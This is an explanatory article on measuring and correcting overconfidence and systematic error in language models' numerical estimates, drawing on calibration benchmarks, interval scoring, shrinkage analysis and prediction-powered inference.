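Suppose a researcher asks a model for the average body mass of each of 100 mammal species, with a 90% range for each estimate, and checks the ranges against a database. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of the ranges will contain the database value. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident.

Bad luck could not explain a hit rate of 60% on 100 independent questions. A model well calibrated at 90% would typically get about 90 hits, give or take three (√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1)). Six hits out of ten would be weaker evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated model would get six or fewer about once in 80 tests.

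The hit rate can also be used to estimate roughly how much too narrow the ranges are. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a range has to extend 1.64 standard deviations on each side to contain the truth 90% of the time, but only 0.84 to contain it 60% of the time. The model's ranges would then be about half as wide as they should be. But if the true value lay below the range in 35 of the 40 misses, the model would mainly be overestimating, and doubling the width would be a poor remedy.

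A model could reach a perfect hit rate by answering that every mammal weighs between a milligram and a thousand tonnes. Several tests therefore use an interval score, which penalises width as well as misses. For 90% ranges it is

score = width of range + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

A range's score is its width plus 20 times its distance from the true value, and lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. If the true unemployment rate is 4.1%, a range of 3% to 5% scores 2 and a range of 0% to 30% scores 30. A range of 5% to 6% scores 1 + 20 × 0.9, or 19.

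### OpenEstimate: models against a handful of real records

OpenEstimate has 178 questions about averages, with 74 from an American health survey, 61 from PitchBook, a database of company finances, and 43 from job listings on Glassdoor. Renda and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They left the smaller Llama out of most comparisons because it misread units so badly.

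For each question, the model chose a type of distribution (normal, log-normal or beta) and its parameters. The researchers compared the result with an estimate from a few real records. For the mean weight of a group of patients, for example, they estimated the mean from five patients drawn at random from that group. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the five-record estimates, and some were much larger.

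A model's distribution can still be useful as a starting point, or prior, that somebody then updates with data. Suppose a model puts a group's mean weight at 90 kg with a standard deviation of 5, and five real patients average 80 kg with a standard error of 8. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

(90/5² + 80/8²) / (1/5² + 1/8²) ≈ 87 kg

An overconfident prior can do more harm than a vague one. If the model had given a standard deviation of 1, the result would have been 89.8 kg, and the data from the five patients would barely have affected it.

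The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from real records alone, and how often combining the two beat the records alone.

| Dataset | Real records | o4-mini alone was closer | o4-mini plus records was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| Health survey | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |
| Company finances | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Company finances | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
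| Job listings | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Job listings | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |

Starting from the model's distribution usually gave better estimates than starting with no information, even for job listings, where the model alone did poorly. With 30 health records, however, it no longer made a difference. For company finances, o4-mini did as well against estimates from 30 records as against estimates from five, probably because a few companies raise very large sums, so even a sample of 30 gives a poor estimate of the average.

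On the health questions, o4-mini beat five records about three times in four, but the models' average errors there were less impressive, so they must have made some large mistakes. To score whole distributions, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, y is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a distribution gets a low score if it is narrow and close to the true value. If the model gives a single number with complete certainty, the score is the absolute error. Compared with five records, o4-mini's score was 1.17 times as high on the health survey, 2.42 times on job listings and 1.01 times on company finances. Only o3-mini beat five records on any dataset, with a score 0.99 times theirs on company finances.

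If a model is calibrated, the true value falls in the lowest quarter of its distribution 25% of the time. For every model it fell there more often, so the models tended to overestimate. On company finances, true values also fell too often in the highest quarter, so the distributions were too narrow. Even for the best models, it took three standard deviations either side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.28 for a calibrated normal distribution. On job listings, some distributions were too wide.

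Narrower distributions tended to have smaller errors on the health survey, but not reliably on the other two datasets, so a user could not count on the width to identify accurate estimates. Changing the prompt, temperature or amount of reasoning made little difference.

### Other tests of ranges

The confidence level requested in a prompt seems to have little effect on how often small models' ranges contain the right answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a set of questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. When they asked GPT-4o mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, the ranges contained the right answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. Across several small models, 99% ranges contained it about 65% of the time on average.

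GPT-4o mini's word probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges. When the researchers built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible power of ten, the hit rates rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. These ranges had better interval scores than the stated ones at the 95% and 99% confidence levels, but worse scores at 90%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it sees only a random part of the range of values it considers possible, and so ignores the extremes. This would explain why the hit rate stays at about 60% whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. If so, asking repeatedly and taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit could recover the full range. The hypothesis describes the pattern well but doesn't identify what in the model would cause it.

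Larger and newer models are overconfident too. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. A hundred of the questions were about country statistics, such as rates of diabetes and obesity. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't reliably increase how often they contained the true value.

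The researchers then used questions with known answers to widen the ranges. They divided each error by the width of the model's range, found the value q that 95% of these ratios stayed below, and replaced each range with the estimate plus or minus q times the old width. This brought most hit rates close to 95%. Typical values of q were 2 to 5. The researchers describe this as widening the ranges two to five times, but the true factor is twice that. With q = 2, a range of 4 to 6 around an estimate of 5 becomes 1 to 9, which is four times as wide. A 95% range that has to be made four to ten times wider contains very little information about the model's uncertainty.

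On questions from the American health survey, the median of these models' estimates was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The models tested in OpenEstimate tended to overestimate figures from the same survey. The two tests used different questions and models, so the direction of error on one set of health statistics may not be the same on another.

Hit rates were higher when models could consult documents. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), eleven models searched news articles and then gave 90% ranges for 1,000 numbers that would become known later, such as the 2025 silver deficit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the lowest, at 61.5%. Most models exceeded 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. If the same drop occurs when models answer from memory, it would be a serious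 weakness for questions about populations.

All eleven models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, which suggests they have some sense of which questions are hard. The relationship may look stronger than it is, because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the widths and the errors by the true value, which makes both ratios large when the true value is small compared with the estimate.

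Models are also overconfident when they analyse data instead of recalling facts. In *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra estimated effects from datasets and gave 95% ranges for them, but only 46% of those ranges contained the true value. Across twelve models, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred roughly in the right place but too narrow, so widening the ranges would help more than shifting them.

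Researchers can also look for contradictions between a model's answers without knowing the right ones. In a small independent project in 2026, a data scientist asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for low, middle and high estimates of the number of bird species in various genera, families and orders. Each question came in a separate session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. A genus cannot contain more species than its family, so if a model's estimates imply otherwise, at least one of them is wrong. Only two answers broke this rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the weaker models sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size.

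The project used 54 questions per model, too few to rank the strongest models. GPT-4o scored best on one common measure of calibration because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied. A good score on that measure can be misleading. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

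### Asking the same question five times

In WorldBench, a test of models from 2023 on country statistics, Moayeri and colleagues asked each question five times. They divided the standard deviation of the five answers by their mean and checked whether countries with more widely spread answers also had larger errors.

| Statistic | Correlation between spread and error |
|---|---|
| Population | 0.75 |
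| Access to electricity | 0.65 |
| Women in parliament | 0.39 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions per person | 0.34 |
| Renewable energy | 0.34 |
| Education spending | 0.33 |
| Agricultural land | 0.32 |
| Unemployment | 0.32 |
| GDP | 0.25 |
| Maternal mortality | 0.16 |
| GDP per person employed | −0.02 |

For population, the spread of a model's repeated answers was a useful warning of error. For unemployment, the correlation between spread and error was 0.32, so spread accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error (0.32²). For GDP per person employed, spread was no help. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling works sometimes but not reliably.

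It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. For repeated answers to one question,

average squared error = (average answer − true value)² + variance of the answers

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not how accurate they are. Suppose a model is asked five times for Nigeria's unemployment rate in 2023 and answers 33.3% each time. It looks certain, but that figure predates a change in the definition of unemployment and is 29 points too high. If it had answered 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, it would look unsure, yet the average of 4% would be almost exactly right.

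The Swiss example in the WorldBench prompt may have caused some of these repeated errors, because answers that stay close to the number in the example will also be close to one another. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### False answers that resemble recall

A model's internal signals similarly fail to reveal some errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. They separated false answers that drew on something the model had learned about the person from those that did not. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions him with that city. For an obscure person, it may just produce a plausible city.

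To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the connections through which the person's name influences the answer. They called an error associated if this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama 3's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The total error rate was therefore lower for the most-viewed people (48% versus 95%), but the share of errors that were associated was higher (29% versus about 1%).

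The researchers then tested how well various signals separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer from Llama 3 above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Against unassociated errors | Against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
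| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well, but associated errors looked much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

Part of this similarity comes from the definition, because an error counts as associated only if the name has more influence on it than on the average correct answer. The share of such errors also depends on where the researchers set that threshold. But other measures, such as the hidden states for the name, showed the same similarity, so the definition is unlikely to explain all of it.

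Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions on which it would make unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Birth dates were the only numerical facts in the study, and both models were small. If the result extends to statistics, the errors hardest to detect would be numbers with a real connection to the entity, such as an old unemployment rate or the figure for a neighbouring year. Invented numbers, such as a made-up weight for an obscure antelope, should be easier to detect.

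### How often leading models decline to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that rewards this, with difficult questions on subjects including business, health, law and science. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Guessing raises the expected score only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

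In the first results, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) published in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the test with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so it cannot explain the rise.

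The leading models reach these scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Together with its net score, this implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered over a third.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of all questions, and 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The newer model answered slightly more questions correctly but also guessed more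 often.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model good. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong figure in a report does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini 4 Carbon's score stays at about 45, while Claude Fable 5.1's falls to about 2.

These questions are not specifically about countries, athletes or animals. GPT-5 also had a hallucination rate of 11% in the small cricket test described earlier. But declining to answer is a crude response to a numerical question. A model that doesn't know an antelope's exact weight may still know that it is between 20 and 60 kg, and a well-calibrated range would give the user that information.

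## How to find and correct systematic errors

A range shows how far off a single figure might be, but not whether a model's figures for a whole group of countries tend to be too high or too low. Anyone with reference data and a few hundred of the model's answers can check for this and then correct much of the error.

### An audit step by step

These steps use unemployment as the example, but they work for any attribute with published values.

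1. Write a question that has only one correct answer, by naming the definition, the unit and the year. Otherwise an answer that follows Nigeria's old definition of unemployment will count as an overestimate.
2. Divide the countries into groups by coverage, using a proxy such as page views, and by value, using the model's own first answers if the true values are not yet known. Pick countries at random within each group and note what share of the group they make up. A sample of famous countries would miss errors on obscure ones, and a sample of countries with similar rates would reveal nothing about shrinkage.
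3. Ask each question several times, in separate sessions and in two or three wordings, and take the median answer. This reduces errors that vary between answers, though not those that a model repeats every time.
4. Count the refusals and unusable replies for each group. A model that declines the hardest questions about one region will otherwise look more accurate there than it is.
5. Compute the signed log error of each median answer.
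6. Compare the average error between groups, plot the estimates against the true values, and check whether the errors are related to popularity among countries with similar true values.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a systematic error. If the signed log errors within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 50 countries has a standard error of 0.07 (0.5/√50). That is small enough to detect a systematic error of about 15%, but not one of 5%.

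For percentages, it is better to compare odds, which are the share divided by the rest. The size of the error is then the same whether the question asks for the share of people with electricity or without it. For example, answering 98% instead of 99% changes the logarithm of the odds by −0.70, and answering 2% instead of 1% changes it by +0.70.

Popularity needs care because it is related to the true values themselves. Famous countries tend to have large populations, and shrinkage makes estimates of large populations too low. Errors would therefore become more negative with fame even if fame had no effect of its own. A regression can separate the two:

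log(estimate) = a + b × log(true value) + c × log(page views)

If c is positive, the model gives higher figures for the better-known of two countries with the same population, wrongly treating fame as a sign of size. Absolute errors cannot show this because they don't include the direction of the error. For example, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* found smaller errors for richer, better-connected countries, but that result doesn't show whether the estimates for other countries were too high or too low.

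A few unusual countries can also change a fitted line. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared six models' predictions with survey answers from 66 countries and territories. Its main country comparison left out Iraq because Iraq was so far from the rest. Fitting the line with and without such cases shows how much they affect it.

### Why sensible estimates shrink towards the average

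A model may have no exact unemployment rate for a country, only some evidence from news stories and from what it has learned about the region. Call this evidence x. It equals the true rate t plus an error e:

x = t + e

Across all countries, the true rates have an average of m and a variance of V. The errors average zero, have a variance of E and are unrelated to the true rates. The model could simply answer x, or it could move part of the way towards the average:

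estimate = m + w(x − m)

If w is 1, the estimate is the evidence itself, and if w is 0, every country gets the average. Replacing x with t + e gives the error of the estimate:

estimate − t = we − (1 − w)(t − m)

The average squared error is therefore

w²E + (1 − w)²V

A large w lets in more of the noise, and a small w ignores more of the real differences between countries. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

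w = V / (V + E)

The weight w is the share of the variation in the evidence that is real. Suppose the average rate is 8%, and the true rates and the errors in the evidence both have a variance of 16, so w is 0.5. If the evidence suggests 20%, the best estimate is 14%, halfway between the two. This method gives an average squared error of 8, compared with 16 for either using the raw evidence or always answering 8%.

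Countries with a true rate of 20% will then get an average estimate of 14%, and those with a true rate of 4% will get 6%. On a plot of estimates against true values, the slope is w, or 0.5. The model systematically underestimates high rates and overestimates low ones, even though no other straight-line rule would be more accurate. A slope below one can therefore reflect sensible caution rather than prejudice.

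Reversing the plot, so that it shows true values against estimates, reveals whether the model shrinks its estimates by the right amount. With the best w, countries that get an estimate of 14% have true rates that average 14%, so the slope is exactly one. A slope above one means that the model shrinks too much, and moving its estimates further from the average would make them more accurate. If the slope is already one, moving them further out would only add back noise.

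Errors in the reference data can also produce a slope below one when estimates are plotted against published values. If a database bases a rare antelope's average weight on two unusually heavy animals, a model that gives the true average will seem to underestimate the weight.

*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) explains people's errors with the same reasoning. Americans in one poll estimated that over 20% of the population was gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true share was probably closer to 3%. In the paper's data from 14 countries, people overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones whatever the topic, as they do when judging the share of black dots on a screen. Commentators often blame errors like the one in the poll on fear or media coverage instead.

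Language models can behave similarly when they estimate quantities given in the prompt. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models tasks such as estimating the ratio between the lengths of two lines. In one version of this task, Llama 4 Maverick's answers were pulled towards the middle of the range. This result is little evidence about memory, because the model didn't have to recall the lengths. The researchers also point out that simpler strategies, such as staying close to a fixed number, produce the same straight-line relationship between true values and answers.

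Ma and colleagues tested whether models relied more on their expectations when the evidence got worse, such as when an image was blurred. An audit of recalled figures can run a similar test by comparing the slope of recalled against true values at different levels of coverage. If a model weights its evidence appropriately, the slope should be close to one for well-covered countries and lower for obscure ones.

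### Telling a lean against one group from shrinkage

Shrinkage can look like prejudice when groups really differ. In an invented example, true unemployment averages 12% in region A and 6% in region B, and the regions have equal numbers of countries, so the overall average is 9%. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of three models, each with a w of 0.5.

| Model | Average error, A | Average error, B | Error at a true rate of 9%, A | Error at a true rate of 9%, B |
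|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks every country towards 9% | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinks each country towards its region's average | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shrinks towards 9%, then adds 2 points in region A | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 | 0 |

The first model gives the same estimates for countries with the same true rate, although it seems to favor region A. The third is biased against region A, but shrinkage hides most of the bias, so its average error is smaller there than in region B. Comparing countries with the same true rate reveals the bias.

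The second model would also look faulty on that comparison alone, even though its average error is zero in both regions. It uses the region as evidence, which is reasonable when it has little other information about a country, but unfair to a country in region A that does better than its neighbours. Both comparisons are needed to distinguish the three models. The regions may also need separate slopes, since a model with less evidence about one region should shrink its estimates more there. This shrinkage raises low values and lowers high ones, whereas a constant lean moves all of them in the same direction.

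Experiments on people have used the same comparison. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes studies in which participants saw sets of Black and White faces and estimated the share of each. Participants overestimated a 25% share more when those faces were Black than when they were White. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) disputed the conclusion that social knowledge caused this difference, noting that it rested on a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar report the same difference in a preregistered replication.

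Another of their results suggests a test that also works for models. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. Shrinkage towards an average cannot move an estimate past that average. So if a model's unemployment figures for a group of low-unemployment countries are above the average for all countries, shrinkage towards that average cannot be the whole explanation.

### Arithmetic checks

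Some errors are visible without any reference data, because certain figures have to fit together. Population density times area should equal population, and gold, silver and bronze medals should add up to the total. In terms of signed log errors, the gap in the first check is

gap = error in density + error in area − error in population

A country's population should equal its density times its area, so a mismatch between a model's figures shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Figures that match can still be wrong if their errors cancel, as when population and density are both 20% too high. Similarly, an athlete's medal total can be right even if the model has counted a silver as a gold. Asking for each figure in a separate session prevents the model from calculating the last one to fit its earlier answers. The definitions must also match. Density figures usually use land area,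 so multiplying them by a total area that includes lakes produces a mismatch even when every figure is correct.

Asking for shares that should total 100% can reveal shrinkage. If five groups each make up 20% of a population and a model moves each estimate halfway towards 50%, its estimates will be 35% each and total 175%. The polling firm YouGov notes that misestimates are easier to make in surveys like its own, which don't require people's answers to total 100%. Leaving out that requirement is useful in an audit, because forcing the shares to add up would hide the problem.

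*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found contradictions even between simple related facts, such as a model giving different dates for the same event. The paper also proposes ways to repair contradictions, but acknowledges that they don't ensure that the answers are correct. For example, a model's figures can all be consistent with each other but come from the wrong year.

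### Slips of scale and unit

Errors by a factor of exactly 10, 1,000 or 2.2 suggest a misplaced decimal point, a figure in thousands, or a confusion of pounds and kilograms. National statistics offices look for similar mistakes in business survey forms. Statistics Netherlands treats "thousand-errors" as a typical systematic error that can badly distort a published total. According to *Algorithms for correcting sign errors and rounding errors in business survey data*, staff can correct a systematic error by rule once they have identified it, because they know how it arose.

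With base-10 logarithms, these factors give signed errors of 1, 3 and 0.34, so unit slips show up as clusters at those values. A single error near one of them can be a coincidence. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 3% of them will put the answer within 5% of 2.2 times the true value, but only about one in 5,000 will put it that close to ten times the true value. Without reference data, an auditor can compare a suspicious weight with those of related species, although this fails if the model made the same slip for all of them.

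Another check is to ask for the same quantity in two units. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested seven open models on food prices, distances between cities and GDP per person in 112 currencies. They scored answers by subtracting the average percentage error from 100, with each error capped at 100%. On food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram but 29 per pound. For city distances in such countries, switching from kilometres to miles lowered its score by only 4 points.

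Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the loss in accuracy for the largest ones, which evidently recalled the figure in the usual unit and then converted it. An auditor should therefore ask in the unit that most sources use and do the conversion separately. If a model's answers in two units agree after conversion, it converted correctly, but the original figure may still be wrong.

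### Reworded questions and favoured numbers

Rewording a question can expose figures that a model doesn't reproduce reliably. In *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers to simple numerical questions, such as how many of a certain part an object has, when the wording changed. Their wrong answers mostly tended towards the number that defines the object, such as three for a tricycle. A model may give this kind of wrong answer however the question is worded.

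When a model answers differently after a question is reworded, that isn't always a sign of error. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested whether models give different demographic groups the same facts. Consistency was lower on topics such as housing costs, where figures change quickly and many sources exist, so some of the conflicting answers may each have come from a real publication.

The check itself can also be wrong. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), models wrote a question to fit a given answer and then answered that question. They were fairly consistent when the given answer was text but often failed when it was a number. In these failures, the question was usually wrong, sometimes along with the second answer. In one case, Claude Opus correctly answered its own question by subtracting the five countries with a veto from the 193 members of the United Nations, but the result, 188, was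 not the number it had been given.

Too many round numbers suggest that a model is estimating. Among 200 unemployment rates given to one decimal place, about 20 should end in .0, give or take four. If 60 do, the model has probably rounded many guesses. An even more obvious sign is the same figure for every place, as when Llama 3 gave every German district the same number of hospital beds.

The absence of round numbers is weak evidence that a model is recalling figures rather than guessing. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to pick any number in a range. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, chose numbers ending in 5 more often than chance would predict, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. The chatbot versions avoided round numbers. Picking a number freely differs from estimating a country's unemployment rate, but the same habit could make a guess look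 like a precise memory.

Models may also prefer some digits. By Benford's law, the share of numbers in many real datasets that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

According to Benford's law, in many datasets about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in the training text of the OLMo 2 model. They then gave six open models numerical problems, including calculations, whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote small digits too often. For example, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers instead of 10%. The first wrong digit in an answer was even more likely to be small.

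Shao and colleagues tested calculation, not memory, but if models also favor low leading digits when recalling figures, wrong answers with the right number of digits will tend to be too low. An auditor can't detect this bias just by counting leading digits, because real populations follow Benford's law fairly closely, and even a perfect model would produce a list in which about 30% of the populations begin with 1.

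### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Checking one model's answers against another's is useful only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

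Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the measured agreement, because models that gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Neither explanation makes agreement stronger evidence that an answer is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the study's claim that the group has knowledge that voting cannot recover.

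The closest evidence on numbers comes from Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly features such as a house's location are related to outcomes such as its price. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between rewordings and between the two companies' models. If k answers each have an error variance of s² and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

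s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging 20 answers would reduce the typical error by 78% if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, the reduction is about 2%. This fits Zou and Liu's finding that averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using one.

Much of the shared error in their study arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own, when the task called for its effect with the other features held fixed. Two models that both use an old definition of unemployment would similarly agree on a wrong figure. The study did not test facts about particular entities, but Manvi and colleagues also found that different models misjudged many of the same places. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a figure is right.

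Asking one model for several estimates in a single reply is no better. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one probability, and when asked for five with weights, it gave figures between 0.5% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates are not independent because they come from one reply. In another experiment, asking for weights as well as several estimates increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points.

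### Correcting an average with a small checked sample

Checking some of the answers against reference data makes it possible to correct an average without checking them all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method for machine-learning predictions in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for averages it is the same as a formula that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s:

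corrected average = average of all the model's estimates + average of (truth − estimate) in the checked sample

Suppose someone wants the average unemployment rate of 200 countries, counting each country equally. A model estimates the rate for each one, and the person looks up the true rates of 40 countries chosen at random. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | All 200 countries | The 40 checked |
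|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Average true rate | unknown | 7.6% |
| Average of truth − estimate | unknown | −1.4 points |

The corrected average is 8.6 − 1.4, or 7.2%. This is lower than the 7.6% in the checked sample because the sample happened to include more high-unemployment countries than usual. We can tell because the estimates average 9.0% in the sample but 8.6% overall.

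The standard error of the corrected average depends on how much the differences between truth and estimate vary. For n checked countries out of N, with a standard deviation of s for these differences, Mozer gives the squared standard error as

(1 − n/N) × s²/n

If s, the standard deviation of the differences, is 2 points, the corrected average has a standard error of √(0.8 × 4/40), or 0.28 points, and a 95% range from about 6.6% to 7.8%. True rates vary more than the differences do. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of the 40 checked countries alone would have a standard error of 0.71 points and a 95% range from 6.2% to 9.0%. Matching the corrected average's precision without the model would require looking up about 122 countries.

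*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that if a model's estimates explain half of the variation in the true values, they roughly halve the number of cases somebody has to check. Its formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 checked cases.

### When the correction fails

The checked countries must be representative of the rest. Countries with easily available statistics are mostly rich, and models' errors tend to be smaller for rich countries, so checking only those countries will make the correction too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that no version of the method avoids this problem when the chance of checking a case depends on its unknown true value. An estimate from the checked sample alone would also be misleading.

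A sample can deliberately over-represent obscure countries, as the audit's does, if the calculation accounts for it. The simplest way is to correct each group separately and then combine the results, weighting each group by its real size. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version that uses survey weights.

Applying one correction to all countries does not fix comparisons between regions. Suppose the model overstates unemployment by 3.5 points in a region of 50 countries and by 0.7 points in the other 150. Subtracting the average overstatement of 1.4 points gives the right overall average. But the gap between the region and the rest is still off by 2.8 points, and Mozer points out that checking more countries does not reduce this error. Each region needs its own correction. A random sample of 40 would include only about ten countries from the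 smaller region, so anyone comparing the regions should check more there.

Another common mistake is using the same checked countries to choose a prompt and to correct its errors. If somebody tries ten prompts, keeps the one that does best on the 40 checked countries and then uses the same 40 for the correction, the errors will look smaller than they are for other countries. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it makes the ranges too narrow. Choosing the prompt on a different set of countries avoids the problem.

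Poor estimates can make the result less precise than the checked sample alone. If the estimates vary as much as the true values do, their correlation with the truth must exceed 0.5 before the basic formula helps. A tuned version multiplies the model's contribution by a factor close to the slope of true values against estimates, so that it gives less weight to a poor model. However, someone has to estimate this factor from the same few checked cases. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for bell-curve data and a very large unchecked group, the tuned version helps only if the correlation is above

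1/√(n − 2)

That is 0.16 with 40 checked cases and 0.35 with ten.

A few enormous values can also make the correction inaccurate. The United States and China contribute more to total GDP than a hundred small economies, but a random sample of 40 countries may include neither. Looking up the largest countries individually and sampling the rest works better.

Finally, a corrected average doesn't correct the figure for any particular country. For that, an auditor can fit a line to the checked cases:

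log(true value) = c + d × log(estimate)

If a model always answers 20% too high, d will be 1 and c will be −0.18, so the line will divide every estimate by 1.2. If the model already shrinks its estimates by the right amount, c will be 0 and d will be 1, so the line will leave them unchanged. The remaining errors look random to the auditor, who can remove them only by looking up each country's true value.
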